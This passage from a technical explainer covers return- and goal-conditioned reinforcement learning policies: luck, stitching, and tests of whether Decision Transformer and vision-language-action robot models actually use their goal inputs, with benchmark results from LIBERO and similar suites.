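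These results cover a single round of training on fixed recordings. For agents that keep collecting new episodes and retraining, Štrupl and colleagues proved a guarantee in nearly deterministic environments. It applies to the agent's success rate but not to its individual actions, which a tiny amount of randomness can change abruptly from the second round on. It holds after any fixed number of rounds. For unlimited rounds, it holds in two special cases, and in general if each update mixes in some uniformly random actions.

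### Luck

Sometimes the target is achievable and common in the data, and the policy still fails to deliver it. Paster and colleagues give an example with three actions, which the recorded agent chose equally often. The first always earns 1. The second is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, because its losses are large. The third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1. An operator asks for 1:

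| Action | Share of recordings | Chance of earning 1 | Share of recordings that earned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The policy imitates the last column, so it picks the sure payment only two times in three. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data does not help, since unlimited data would give these same proportions. The cause is the same survivorship bias as with the freight elevator, because the episodes that earned 1 include the first gamble only when it did not lose.

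Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy reliably achieves an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no information about how chance events turned out. A return usually does, so their method, ESPER, groups episodes in a way that does not help predict chance events and labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example, each action gets its own group, and a request for 1 selects only the sure payment. In a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer and 70% for CQL.

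Schmidhuber's original paper suggested using expected returns in random environments. Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, in which case the policy blends them. They replace the return with a learned code for the rest of the episode and train it to contain no information about chance events. A value function then chooses the code with the highest expected return. This makes the method somewhat more complicated, and the operator no longer enters a target return.

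### Conservative improvement

A policy that exactly imitates the successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the recorded behavior, even if some of those successes were lucky. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this for the case where each episode either succeeds or fails. It also shows that, to a first approximation, the procedure makes the largest improvement possible within a limit, determined by the data, on how far the policy may move from the recorded behavior.

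In the gambling example, suppose success means earning exactly 1. The recorded agent succeeded half the time, and the new policy succeeds 5/6 of the time (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2). Its average return is poor because the definition of success treats a large loss the same as a small one. Russo warns of a similar problem with the common practice of counting every return above a threshold as a success, which can make the policy improve faster, but at something other than the real objective.

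The improvement depends on how much the actions' success rates differ. For a single decision, the relative gain in success rate is the variance of those rates divided by the square of their mean. In the example, the rates are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the variance is 1/6, the squared mean is 1/4, and the gain is two-thirds.

Imitating successes barely changes the policy when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded agent chose them equally often. Imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the possible gain. With enough data, a value-based method would always choose the better action.

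The guarantee is relative to all the recorded behavior combined, so it is consistent with the earlier example in which imitation lowered the robot's success at reaching B from 100% to about 87%. Of all the recorded trips in that example, including those meant for the basement, 60% reached B. The new policy did better than this average but worse than the robot had done when its goal was B.

Language model developers also use success conditioning, for instance when they train a model on its own correct answers. Each action the model takes adds a word or part of a word to the text, so its result does not depend on luck.

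### Stitching

Suppose the day-shift recordings start in the lobby. Some go through junction J to depot A, and others leave through the front door. The night-shift recordings start at the loading bay and go through J to depot B. No recording starts in the lobby and ends at depot B.

The training data includes examples with the robot in the lobby and examples with goal B, but none with both. So when the robot is in the lobby and its goal is B, nothing in the network's training favors the corridor to J over the front door. A value function can solve this by giving J a high value for goal B, because night-shift trips reached B from J, and giving the corridor a high value because it leads to J.

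Joining parts of different episodes is called stitching. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, define it as reaching a goal from a starting point when the data contain both, but never in the same episode. More recordings of the same two shifts would not help, because they would also lack a trip from the lobby to B. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a small example in which return conditioning fails to stitch even with unlimited data.

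Ghugare and colleagues found that in maze tasks designed to require stitching, most of the start-goal pairs already occurred together in the training data, so the methods' earlier success on those tasks did not show that they could stitch. They made new recordings in which each agent stayed in its own part of the maze, then tested starts and goals in different parts. Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled. Ten times as much data hardly improved Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

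Target returns have the same problem. In another of their tests, each recorded agent collected one of two keys, for a reward of 1. At test time, the policy had to collect both, for a return of 2, which no recorded episode had earned.

They created the missing pairs. For example, the program starts with a recorded step from the lobby toward J, labeled with J as its goal. It looks for another episode that passes close to J, finds a night-shift trip, and replaces the goal with a later point on that trip, such as B. The data now include an example of how to start from the lobby when the goal is B. This improved results by a factor of up to 2.5. However, the program needs a way to judge which places are close together, and two places on opposite sides of a wall can look close.

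*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the policy an extra input, an estimate of how likely the recorded behavior is to reach the goal after a given action. The network also learns to predict the highest estimate among the recorded actions, and at run time the policy receives this prediction as its target. In the lobby, the target would in effect specify the action with the best chance of reaching B. But the estimates come from goals reached later in the same episode, so the network has to generalize to pairs like the lobby and B.

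They also adapted the method to target returns and tested it on six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of three sizes. The method's scores totaled 316.4 out of 600, compared with 126.3 for Decision Transformer and 432.0 for IQL. On one of the two medium-maze datasets, it scored 49.0, compared with 0.8 for Decision Transformer.

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, replaced the search for nearby places with a generative model. Given a situation and an action, the model produces places that the agent might reach later if it could switch between the recorded behaviors. The policy then trains on an equal mix of these imagined goals and real ones. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on tasks that require stitching:

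| Task | Imitation with real goals only | With imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through mazes | 31 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes, from images | 29 | 56 |
| Robot arm | 13 | 52 |

In the point mazes, imagined goals from a model that could not stitch episodes together raised success only to 37%, so most of the gain came from stitching. Ghugare and colleagues' method reached 50%. In the largest maze, success rose from 0% to 54%. On the image tasks, a hierarchical value-based method did better, at 69%.

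The model that generates these imagined goals learns much like a value function, building its predictions for one step on its own predictions for the next. Lawson and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model and only imagined goals, their training is equivalent to weighting each recorded action by its value for the goal. Their method keeps the policy's training simple by moving the value learning into a separate model. Engineers who have a planner can avoid the problem by using it to find a route from the lobby to B.

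### What a target return cannot request

A target return and a goal can both serve as g in π(s, g), but a target return sets only how much of the original reward the policy should collect, and even that imprecisely. If an operator enters a low target for a quiet Sunday, the policy will imitate shifts that earned few points, which may be shifts when the robot kept getting stuck rather than ones when it worked slowly and quietly.

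If the end itself changes, no target return will redirect the policy to the new end, even if the policy matches every target return exactly. Suppose that, in the recordings, each delivery to A earned 10 points and deliveries to B earned nothing. When the end changes to B, entering a target return of 100 still produces deliveries to A. Entering 0 makes the policy imitate episodes that earned nothing, which might include a few trips to B but also breakdowns and hours at the charging dock.

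If the recordings include trips to B, the engineer can recalculate the returns with points for B and retrain the policy without any new driving. To avoid retraining at each change, the engineer has to give the network a more informative input from the start. The command format of upside-down reinforcement learning allows this, because its goal can be a place. The goal could also be a list of separate totals, such as deliveries to A, deliveries to B and units of noise. An operator could then request five deliveries to B and none to A, if the data contain enough episodes like that.

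## Measuring how much behavior depends on the goal input

A policy can have a high success rate while neglecting its goal input, like the robot that always turns left at J and is tested only on deliveries to A. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models that each completed more than 90% of their tasks in one simulated scene. When the instruction changed partway through a task, the models completed the new task only 25% to 40% of the time. The tests below can reveal this neglect and are ordered roughly from the easiest to run to the most informative.

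### Removing the goal

The easiest test is to blank the goal input at run time and measure how far performance falls. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. One model still succeeded 69% of the time without any instruction. High success after blanking shows that the scene alone is enough for those tasks, but the policy might still follow an instruction that conflicted with the scene.

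A drop in success is also ambiguous, because the policy may need the goal or the blank goal may be unlike anything in its training. Some goal formats have no blank value. If the goal is a pair of coordinates, for example, (0, 0) is a real place. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reduces the problem by degrading the instruction in six levels, from the original sentence to gibberish and an empty string.

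Another option is to replace an input with a different valid one. In *LA4VLA* (2026), removing the camera image scattered the robot's movements, but this could have been a reaction to the strange input. When the policy received a different image from the same scene, its movements for two instructed directions were also hard to tell apart. This is better evidence that the policy relied on the image, because the substitute was an ordinary picture.

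### Training a goal-blind policy

An engineer can also train a second policy on the same data without the goal and compare the two. This avoids testing a policy with a blank goal it never saw in training. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on camera images alone. On LIBERO's Object tasks, where each scene has only one task, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a policy that also received instructions. On the Goal tasks, where one scene has many tasks, the policy without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy with them.

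If the scores are equal, the test situations cannot show whether a policy uses its goal. A large gap proves that the goal-conditioned policy gets useful information from its goal in those situations, but the policy may still fail to follow the same goal in a scene where it has only practiced another task.

The two tests can give conflicting results. Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy did the Object tasks almost perfectly, but blanking the instruction reduced the success rate of π0, a vision-language-action model, from 98.8% to 26.8% on the same tasks. A large drop like this therefore doesn't show that the tasks require instructions.

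### Swapping the goal

The counterfactual goal test, already described for J, changes only the goal and keeps the situation fixed. The situation includes any history the policy receives, since a policy might infer its task from its recent movements. Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, therefore kept both the image and the action history identical when they tested the controllers of a simulated four-legged robot.

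Each trial needs at least two scores, one for achieving the new goal and one for doing the old task. Fang and colleagues call the first behavior "faithful" and the second "biased". The two rates need not add up to 100%. In one case from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a policy completed the new task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

If the policy does the old task instead of the new one, that suggests it neglected its goal, but if it does neither, it may only lack the skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for all behavioral tests of this kind. Fang and colleagues help separate the two explanations by scoring contact with the requested object as well as completion of the task. When they also removed the old task's object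 from some scenes, average success at the new task doubled from 20% to 40%, so part of the failure came from the old object's presence rather than a lack of skill.

Chen, Tian and colleagues extend the test to the middle of a task. They stop the robot at several points, switch to each of the other instructions in turn, and run each combination 10 times. With 10 tasks and five stopping points per task, this takes 10 × 9 × 5 × 10 = 4,500 runs. A smaller version of the test scores only the first decision, but the robot can still fail after a correct start. In 768 simulated trips by Serikbayev and colleagues, the first command was correct 83% of the time, but the robot reached its target only 66% of the time. None of the 131 trips that began with a wrong command reached the target.

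A policy that passes the swap test responds correctly to those goals in those situations, but it may have memorized a place for each goal. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found models that responded to a new request by reaching for the spot where the requested object had been during training, even though the object had moved. To detect this, the tester has to move the target as well as change the goal.

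### Plotting achieved against requested return

If the goal is a number, the tester can try many values and plot the results. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, set target returns at intervals of 100, ran each policy 30 times per target and plotted the average return. A policy that achieves exactly the target return produces a diagonal line, and one that ignores the target produces a flat line. They found an almost flat line on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

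Yang and Zhang require, at minimum, that a higher target never lead to worse behavior. A high correlation between target and return, the measure reported for the original Decision Transformer, is weaker evidence. If targets of 20, 40 and 60 produce returns of 50, 51 and 52, the correlation is perfect but the operator has almost no control. Averages can also mislead, because a policy that earns 0 half the time and 100 half the time appears to meet a target of 50. The achieved return also has to level off once the target exceeds the highest return that any policy can achieve.

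For continuous goals, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* uses a quicker measure, the rate at which the action changes when the goal changes slightly. It requires no test runs but detects only local sensitivity. Moving the target by a centimeter inside depot A should not change the turn at J, so the rate there is zero even for a policy that turns correctly for both A and B.

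### Blocking the path from goal to action

The most detailed test changes the network itself. Zhang and colleagues studied π0.5, a successor to π0, in scenes where the requested object had moved. They examined its attention weights, which determine how much each part of a transformer draws on the others. Attention from the object's name followed the object to its new location, but the arm usually went to the old location, so attention weights don't establish what causes an action.

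To find the cause, they separately blocked the two routes that carry the instruction through the network. One passes through the parts that process the image, and the other goes directly to the parts that produce the action. The unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking only the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking only the direct route raised it to 64, because the direct route had been pulling the arm toward the object's old place.

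Blocking a route can also damage the network in ways unrelated to the goal, so a fall in performance is weaker evidence than a rise. The rise to 64 is hard to explain as damage. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same place when nothing has moved, so tests in familiar scenes can easily miss a problem.

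A related method is to try to read the goal from the network's internal activity. Success shows that the activity contains information about the goal, but not that the policy uses it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that new instructions changed a policy's intermediate predictions of its action, but cautions that the size of the change does not show whether the predictions moved toward the new target.

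### Dependence in bits

Conditional mutual information, written I(A;G|S), puts a number on dependence. It measures how many bits the goal G tells an observer about the action A once the situation S is known:

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G).

H is the entropy of the action, which measures how uncertain it is. For a choice between left and right with P(left) = p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

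Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and the policy turns left at J with probability 0.9 when the goal is A and 0.6 when it is B. An observer who doesn't know the goal expects a left turn with probability 0.75, so the choice of turn has an entropy of 0.81 bits. For an observer who knows the goal, the entropy is 0.47 bits for A and 0.97 for B, or 0.72 on average. The goal therefore provides 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 bits of information about the choice, out of a possible 1.

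Serikbayev and colleagues connect this measure to the goal-blind comparison by showing that I(A;G|S) equals the lowest possible prediction error without the goal minus the lowest possible error with it. Error here is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the actual action. At J, the best goal-blind predictor of this policy's turns has an error of 0.81 bits, and the best predictor given the goal has an error of 0.72 bits.

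*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes how to estimate the measure over whole trips. The tester draws a goal, runs the policy, and at each step computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities for that goal and their average over all goals. The divergence is a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. The estimate is the average divergence over steps and trips.

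This average can be misleading for two reasons. First, most steps need no decision. If a trip has 49 corridor steps and one junction, even a perfect policy averages only 0.02 bits per step. Second, Lian and colleagues point out that I(A;G|S) cannot exceed H(G|S), the uncertainty about the goal once the situation is known. If the test includes J only on days when the goal is A, the result is zero for every policy. The tester should therefore assign goals independently of the situation.

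Chen, Tian and colleagues estimate the information at single situations by sampling actions under each instruction, without running whole tasks. Across models and training methods, their estimate correlated with success after a switch at 0.74. They also prove that if switching tasks requires the action probabilities to shift by at least ε, the information must be at least ε²/2 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The shift at J is 0.3, so the minimum is 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits, which is below the actual 0.09 bits. Meeting the minimum is necessary for the switch, but the policy may still choose the wrong action.

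### Dependence is not correctness

A policy that turns right for A and left for B is wrong every time, even though its turns give the full 1 bit of information about the goal. The table compares it with four other policies. "Both correct" is the chance that a policy turns the correct way in both of two trials, one with each goal.

| Policy at J | P(left) for A | P(left) for B | I(A;G\|S) | Average correct | Both correct |
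|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Worked example | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 bits | 65% | 36% |
| Reverses the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0% | 0% |

A policy that ignores the goal can score at most 25% in the last column. If it turns left with probability p whatever the goal, its chance of making both turns correctly is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The average in the second-to-last column is less informative, because a policy that always turns left scores 50% there.

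Serikbayev and colleagues give the general relation between a policy's accuracy and how often its action changes with the goal, assuming it always makes the same choice given the same situation and goal. Let a be the share of situations in which its choice is correct for both goals, and b the share in which it is wrong for both. If left and right are the only options, its action changes with the goal in a share a + b of situations, and its average accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2. A policy that changes its action in half the situations could thus have an accuracy of 75% (a = 0.5, b = 0) or 50% (a = b = 0.25).

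They tested whether such scores for a controller could predict the accuracy of policies trained on the data it generated. Adding a alone improved the prediction model by 0.104 nats and adding b alone improved it by 0.110, compared with 0.059 for the rate of change, whose margin of error included zero. They had not originally planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

### Formal accounts of goal-directedness

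The swap test changes the goal while keeping the environment fixed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the goal fixed and changes the effects of actions. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left finds it 30% of the time. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials and the mouse can learn this, a goal-directed mouse switches to left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

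By this definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent, because its parameters no longer change. The training process and the policy together can be an agent, because retraining in a changed world would produce a different policy. Adding a goal input doesn't change this. A policy that passed every earlier swap test could still turn left for A after the left corridor at J was changed to lead to B, unless its observations revealed the change and its training had taught it to respond. Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to distinguish what a system values for its own sake from what it values for its effects.

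*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a goal predicts behavior. It takes a utility function, which scores outcomes, and considers policies that pursue it with different levels of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the actual behavior than random choice does. A mouse that goes toward visible cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always does.

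If the utility at J is 1 for reaching the requested depot and 0 otherwise, the policy in the worked example, which reaches that depot 65% of the time, has a MEG of about 0.07 bits. The policy that always turns left has a MEG of 0 for this utility, but 1 bit for a utility that rewards reaching A whatever the request. So a policy can be strongly goal-directed while ignoring its goal input.

The policy that reverses the goal also scores a full bit, because MEG gives reliably avoiding an outcome the same score as reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the measure negative for policies that do worse than random would fix this. MEG also depends on which outcomes the tester thinks to include and on the situations where the tester observes the policy.

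### Dependence as a training quantity

Engineers can reward or penalize I(A;G|S) during training, and Strouse and colleagues did both. Rewarding it produced agents whose actions revealed their goal to a partner, and penalizing it produced agents that hid their goal from a competitor.

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) penalized goal dependence for a different reason. Their agent learns a default behavior that works for many goals and departs from it only in "decision states", where the goal makes enough difference to the reward. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the top bar, the only decision state is the junction. Agents trained this way on mazes of two rooms solved mazes of 10 small rooms almost perfectly, while ordinary goal-conditioned agents solved fewer than half. More dependence is therefore not always better, and a policy should be judged by whether its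 actions depend on the goal where they should.

### A minimal test battery

For a policy with a few discrete goals, a short battery covers the main risks:

1. Check that the policy can reach each goal from ordinary starting points. Without this, later failures may only reflect a lack of skill.
2. Choose situations in which the goals call for different actions, and run each with every goal. Record whether the robot does the requested task, the old task or neither, and how often it is right for both goals of a pair.
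3. Change the goal partway through some trips.
4. Repeat some tests with the layout mirrored or the targets moved, so that a memorized direction or place gives the wrong answer.
5. If the policy fails, confirm that the new goal reached the network, then use blocking to find where its influence stops.

The number of trials matters because a policy that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing 30 independent trials in a row. For a numerical goal, the plot of achieved against requested values replaces the second step.

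A planner is the best guide for choosing test situations. The tester queries it with each goal from many places and keeps the places where its action changes with the goal and a wrong action is hard to undo. The policy's own behavior is a less reliable guide. Goyal and colleagues' method finds places where the policy's action already depends on the goal, so it would miss a junction where the policy ignores the goal. Chen, Tian and colleagues decide where to collect more training data by looking for places where the action carries little information about the goal. That search would find the junction, but also every corridor where the goal should make no difference. The places to test first are those where the planner's action changes with the goal and the policy's does not. Some of these tests should keep the old target in view, because removing it can make a policy look more responsive than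 it is.

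## What the tests show about trained policies

Researchers have run these tests mainly on sequence models that take a target return and on robot policies that take a written instruction. Many policies in both groups underuse their goal inputs, but the extent varies widely from task to task.

### Missed target returns

Decision Transformer receives the return-to-go, the reward still to be collected, at every step, so in principle it can slow down as it approaches its target. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. For every target they tried, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line, passed zero and ended far below it, which means the robot kept earning reward at about the same rate after reaching its target.

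When the network chose an action, its first layer gave most of its attention to situations and very little to returns-to-go, which fits the robot's behavior.

To measure how far the policy missed, Tanaka and colleagues picked seven evenly spaced targets from the range of returns in the recordings and rescaled them from 0 to 100. On this scale, a policy that ignored its target and always earned 50 would miss by 28.6 on average. The table gives Decision Transformer's average miss for two kinds of recordings:

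| Simulated robot | Recordings from throughout training | Recordings of one half-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 | 36.9 |
| Hopper | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d | 8.1 | 23.6 |

With the more varied recordings, the policy followed its target fairly well on three of the four robots. With recordings of a single policy, it did worse on Ant and HalfCheetah than a policy that always earned 50 would have. In four Atari games, the average miss ranged from 20.4 in *Pong* to 184.1 in *Qbert*, where results differed greatly between training runs. A redesigned network that cannot skip the returns-to-go cut the miss on Ant from 23.2 to 3.5 with the same varied recordings, so the recordings were not always the problem.

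The evidence on HalfCheetah conflicts. The original Decision Transformer paper reported that returns there almost matched the targets, and the 7.2 in the table is consistent with that. But Yang and Zhang, who found that returns barely changed with the target, measured a root-mean-square error of 30.9 with the same kind of recordings. If their targets were spread evenly over the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 50 would have had a slightly smaller error of 28.9.

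The choice of targets probably explains much of the disagreement. Tanaka and colleagues tested only targets within the range of recorded returns, while Yang and Zhang tested targets across the benchmark's whole scale, including some well above any recorded return. Even the redesigned network, which missed its target by 1.8 on HalfCheetah in the narrower test, missed by 50.2 in the wider one. So a policy can follow its target within the range it trained on but fail outside it.

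A policy that scores higher can also follow its target less closely. QT, a variant of Decision Transformer that uses a value function to improve its actions, raised the total score on nine datasets from 685 to 809, but the average miss from the target also rose, from 21.4 to 34.2. Yang and Zhang explain that such methods push the policy toward the highest-valued action regardless of the target.

### Scenes that give the task away

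For robots given written instructions, the simplest evidence comes from removing the instruction. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, the scene usually identifies the task, but in the Goal suite all ten tasks share one scene.

Fang and colleagues blanked the instruction of three finished models. OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, and π0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, removed the instruction from a small policy while studying which inputs it needed. The table gives these policies' success rates without instructions, in percent, along with those of Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy:

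| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, blank instruction | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, blank instruction | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, blank instruction | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues' small policy | 82.0 | 97.2 | 55.2 | 8.8 |

Four of the five policies score about 10% on the Goal suite, which is what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random or always doing the same one. π0's results don't fit Fang and colleagues' conclusion that all three of their models keep high performance without language.

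Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a policy of only 48.9 million parameters. Without language, its success on the Goal suite fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, while success on each of the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks where the policy can tell the task from the scene, removing language slightly raised success, from 75.8% to 78.5% in plain scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in visually varied ones. Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy scored nearly as high as its counterpart on 24 household tasks from RoboCasa (44.6% against 47.8%).

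High scores on RoboTwin, RoboCasa and three of the LIBERO suites therefore don't show that a policy follows instructions. LIBERO's Goal suite does test this. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds there 97.9% of the time with instructions and 10.0% without, so it uses them when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

Lian and colleagues' test in unfamiliar scenes also supports this. They trained policies on two large sets of real robot recordings. They consider the goal-blind policy's prediction error of 0.13 similar to the 0.08 of the policy with instructions. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the goal-blind policy almost never succeeded, while a policy of the same design with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. They present the goal-blind result as a failure of policies that rely on the scene, but the difference also suggests that the other policy made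 good use of its instructions.

A policy can also encode the requested task correctly and still fail to do it. Chen, Yang and colleagues built a policy that condenses each camera image into 48 vectors, using the instruction to select what to keep. When they changed the instruction but kept the same image, these vectors changed by 49.7%. In a version that passed on all 256 vectors without selection, the change was only 5.4%, and success on the Goal suite fell from 95.8% to 55.8%. In another version, which added a penalty on the amount of information in the 256 vectors, a classifier could read the correct task from them 99.9% of the time, yet the policy succeeded in only 33.6% of trials.

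### Instructions that conflict with the scene

To test policies when the instruction conflicts with the scene's usual task, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF. Its 50 tasks keep LIBERO's scenes but ask for something else that is possible there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. The table gives the percentage of trials, averaged over its four suites:

| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the old task's object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
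|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Lack of skill may explain some of the low completion rates, since 15 of the tasks involve objects that were absent from the models' LIBERO training, but it doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in more than three-quarters of trials.

π0 shows why blanking the instruction is not enough. Its sharp drop without instructions could suggest that it depends on them heavily. When the instruction conflicted with the scene, however, it touched the old task's object more than twice as often as the requested one.

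How often π0 touched the requested object also depended on the type of request. In the suite that asked for background objects in the Spatial scenes, it touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the old one in 37.1%, with some trials counted in both figures because it touched both objects. In the suite that asked for different objects in the Object scenes, it touched the requested object in 6.0% of trials and the old one in 59.4%.

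### Reaching for where the object used to be

Suppose depots A and B are swapped overnight, and new signs at J show the change. A robot that ignores its instruction still turns left. Another robot has learned that "B" means "turn right", so it turns right for B and arrives at A. Before the swap, this robot would have passed every test that changed only the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues looked for both failures in six vision-language-action models, using five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five models closed the gripper where the requested object had been in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. π0.5 closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42.

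This test could not separate the two failures. The old place was where the arm always went in that scene, and it was also where the named object had stood in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the original scene and asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else in its own training scenes. The arm now had three places to choose from:

| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself |
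|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining trials, the gripper closed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues call the behavior of OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA a scene shortcut, because the arm follows the scene's usual task despite the new instruction. They call the behavior of the three π models an instruction shortcut, because the instruction determines where the arm goes, but the arm goes to a remembered place instead of the object in view. Conditional mutual information would be near zero for OpenVLA-OFT and high for π0, although neither policy ever closed the gripper on the requested object.

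The LIBERO-CF results may mix the two failures. In LIBERO's Object suite, each requested object is in one of only two places. An arm that goes to the place it learned for the requested object will therefore often find the old task's object there, and LIBERO-CF counts that as following the old task.

The instruction shortcut can also attach to a direction of movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three models on a simulated coffee task with one object above another. In training, the instruction "red" went with a downward reach, but in the test the red object was on top. A random choice would be correct half the time:

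| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 was almost always wrong about color, so the color word must have strongly affected its movement. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 was closer to chance and often stopped early.

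Another task in the same benchmark resembles the habit at J. Every training episode began with packing a burger, followed by either fries or a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, with no burger, the models still tended to pack the burger first.

### Tracing the failure inside π0.5

As the blocking experiment showed, π0.5 does use the route from instruction to action that passes through the image, but the direct route usually pulls the arm back to the remembered place. Zhang and colleagues also blocked both routes at once:

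| Blocked route | Reached the moved object, of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

The last row shows that the extra reaches gained by blocking the direct route depended on the image route.

These counts are stricter than the 42 reaches reported earlier because they leave out reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target had stood in training, so the arm could have reached it by moving to a memorized position. Even a perfect policy would therefore score well below 200. Full task success, which includes all five tasks, rose from 15 to 81 trials when Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route.

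The same experiment on π0 had a different result. With the direct route blocked, its gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 trials, compared with 197 without the block, and never on the moved object. Blocking the image route also produced no reaches to the moved object under the strict count. In π0, attention from the object's name to the moved object was below the average for the image, whereas in π0.5 it was 6.4 times the average. So π0 may not locate the named object at all.

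The cause of a wrong reach can differ between objects in the same model. For soup and butter, π0.5 attended to the named object, and weakening the direct route improved its reaching. For barbecue sauce, its attention showed little preference for the right object, and the same change didn't help. An engineer who sees only that the arm went to the wrong place cannot tell which fault to fix.

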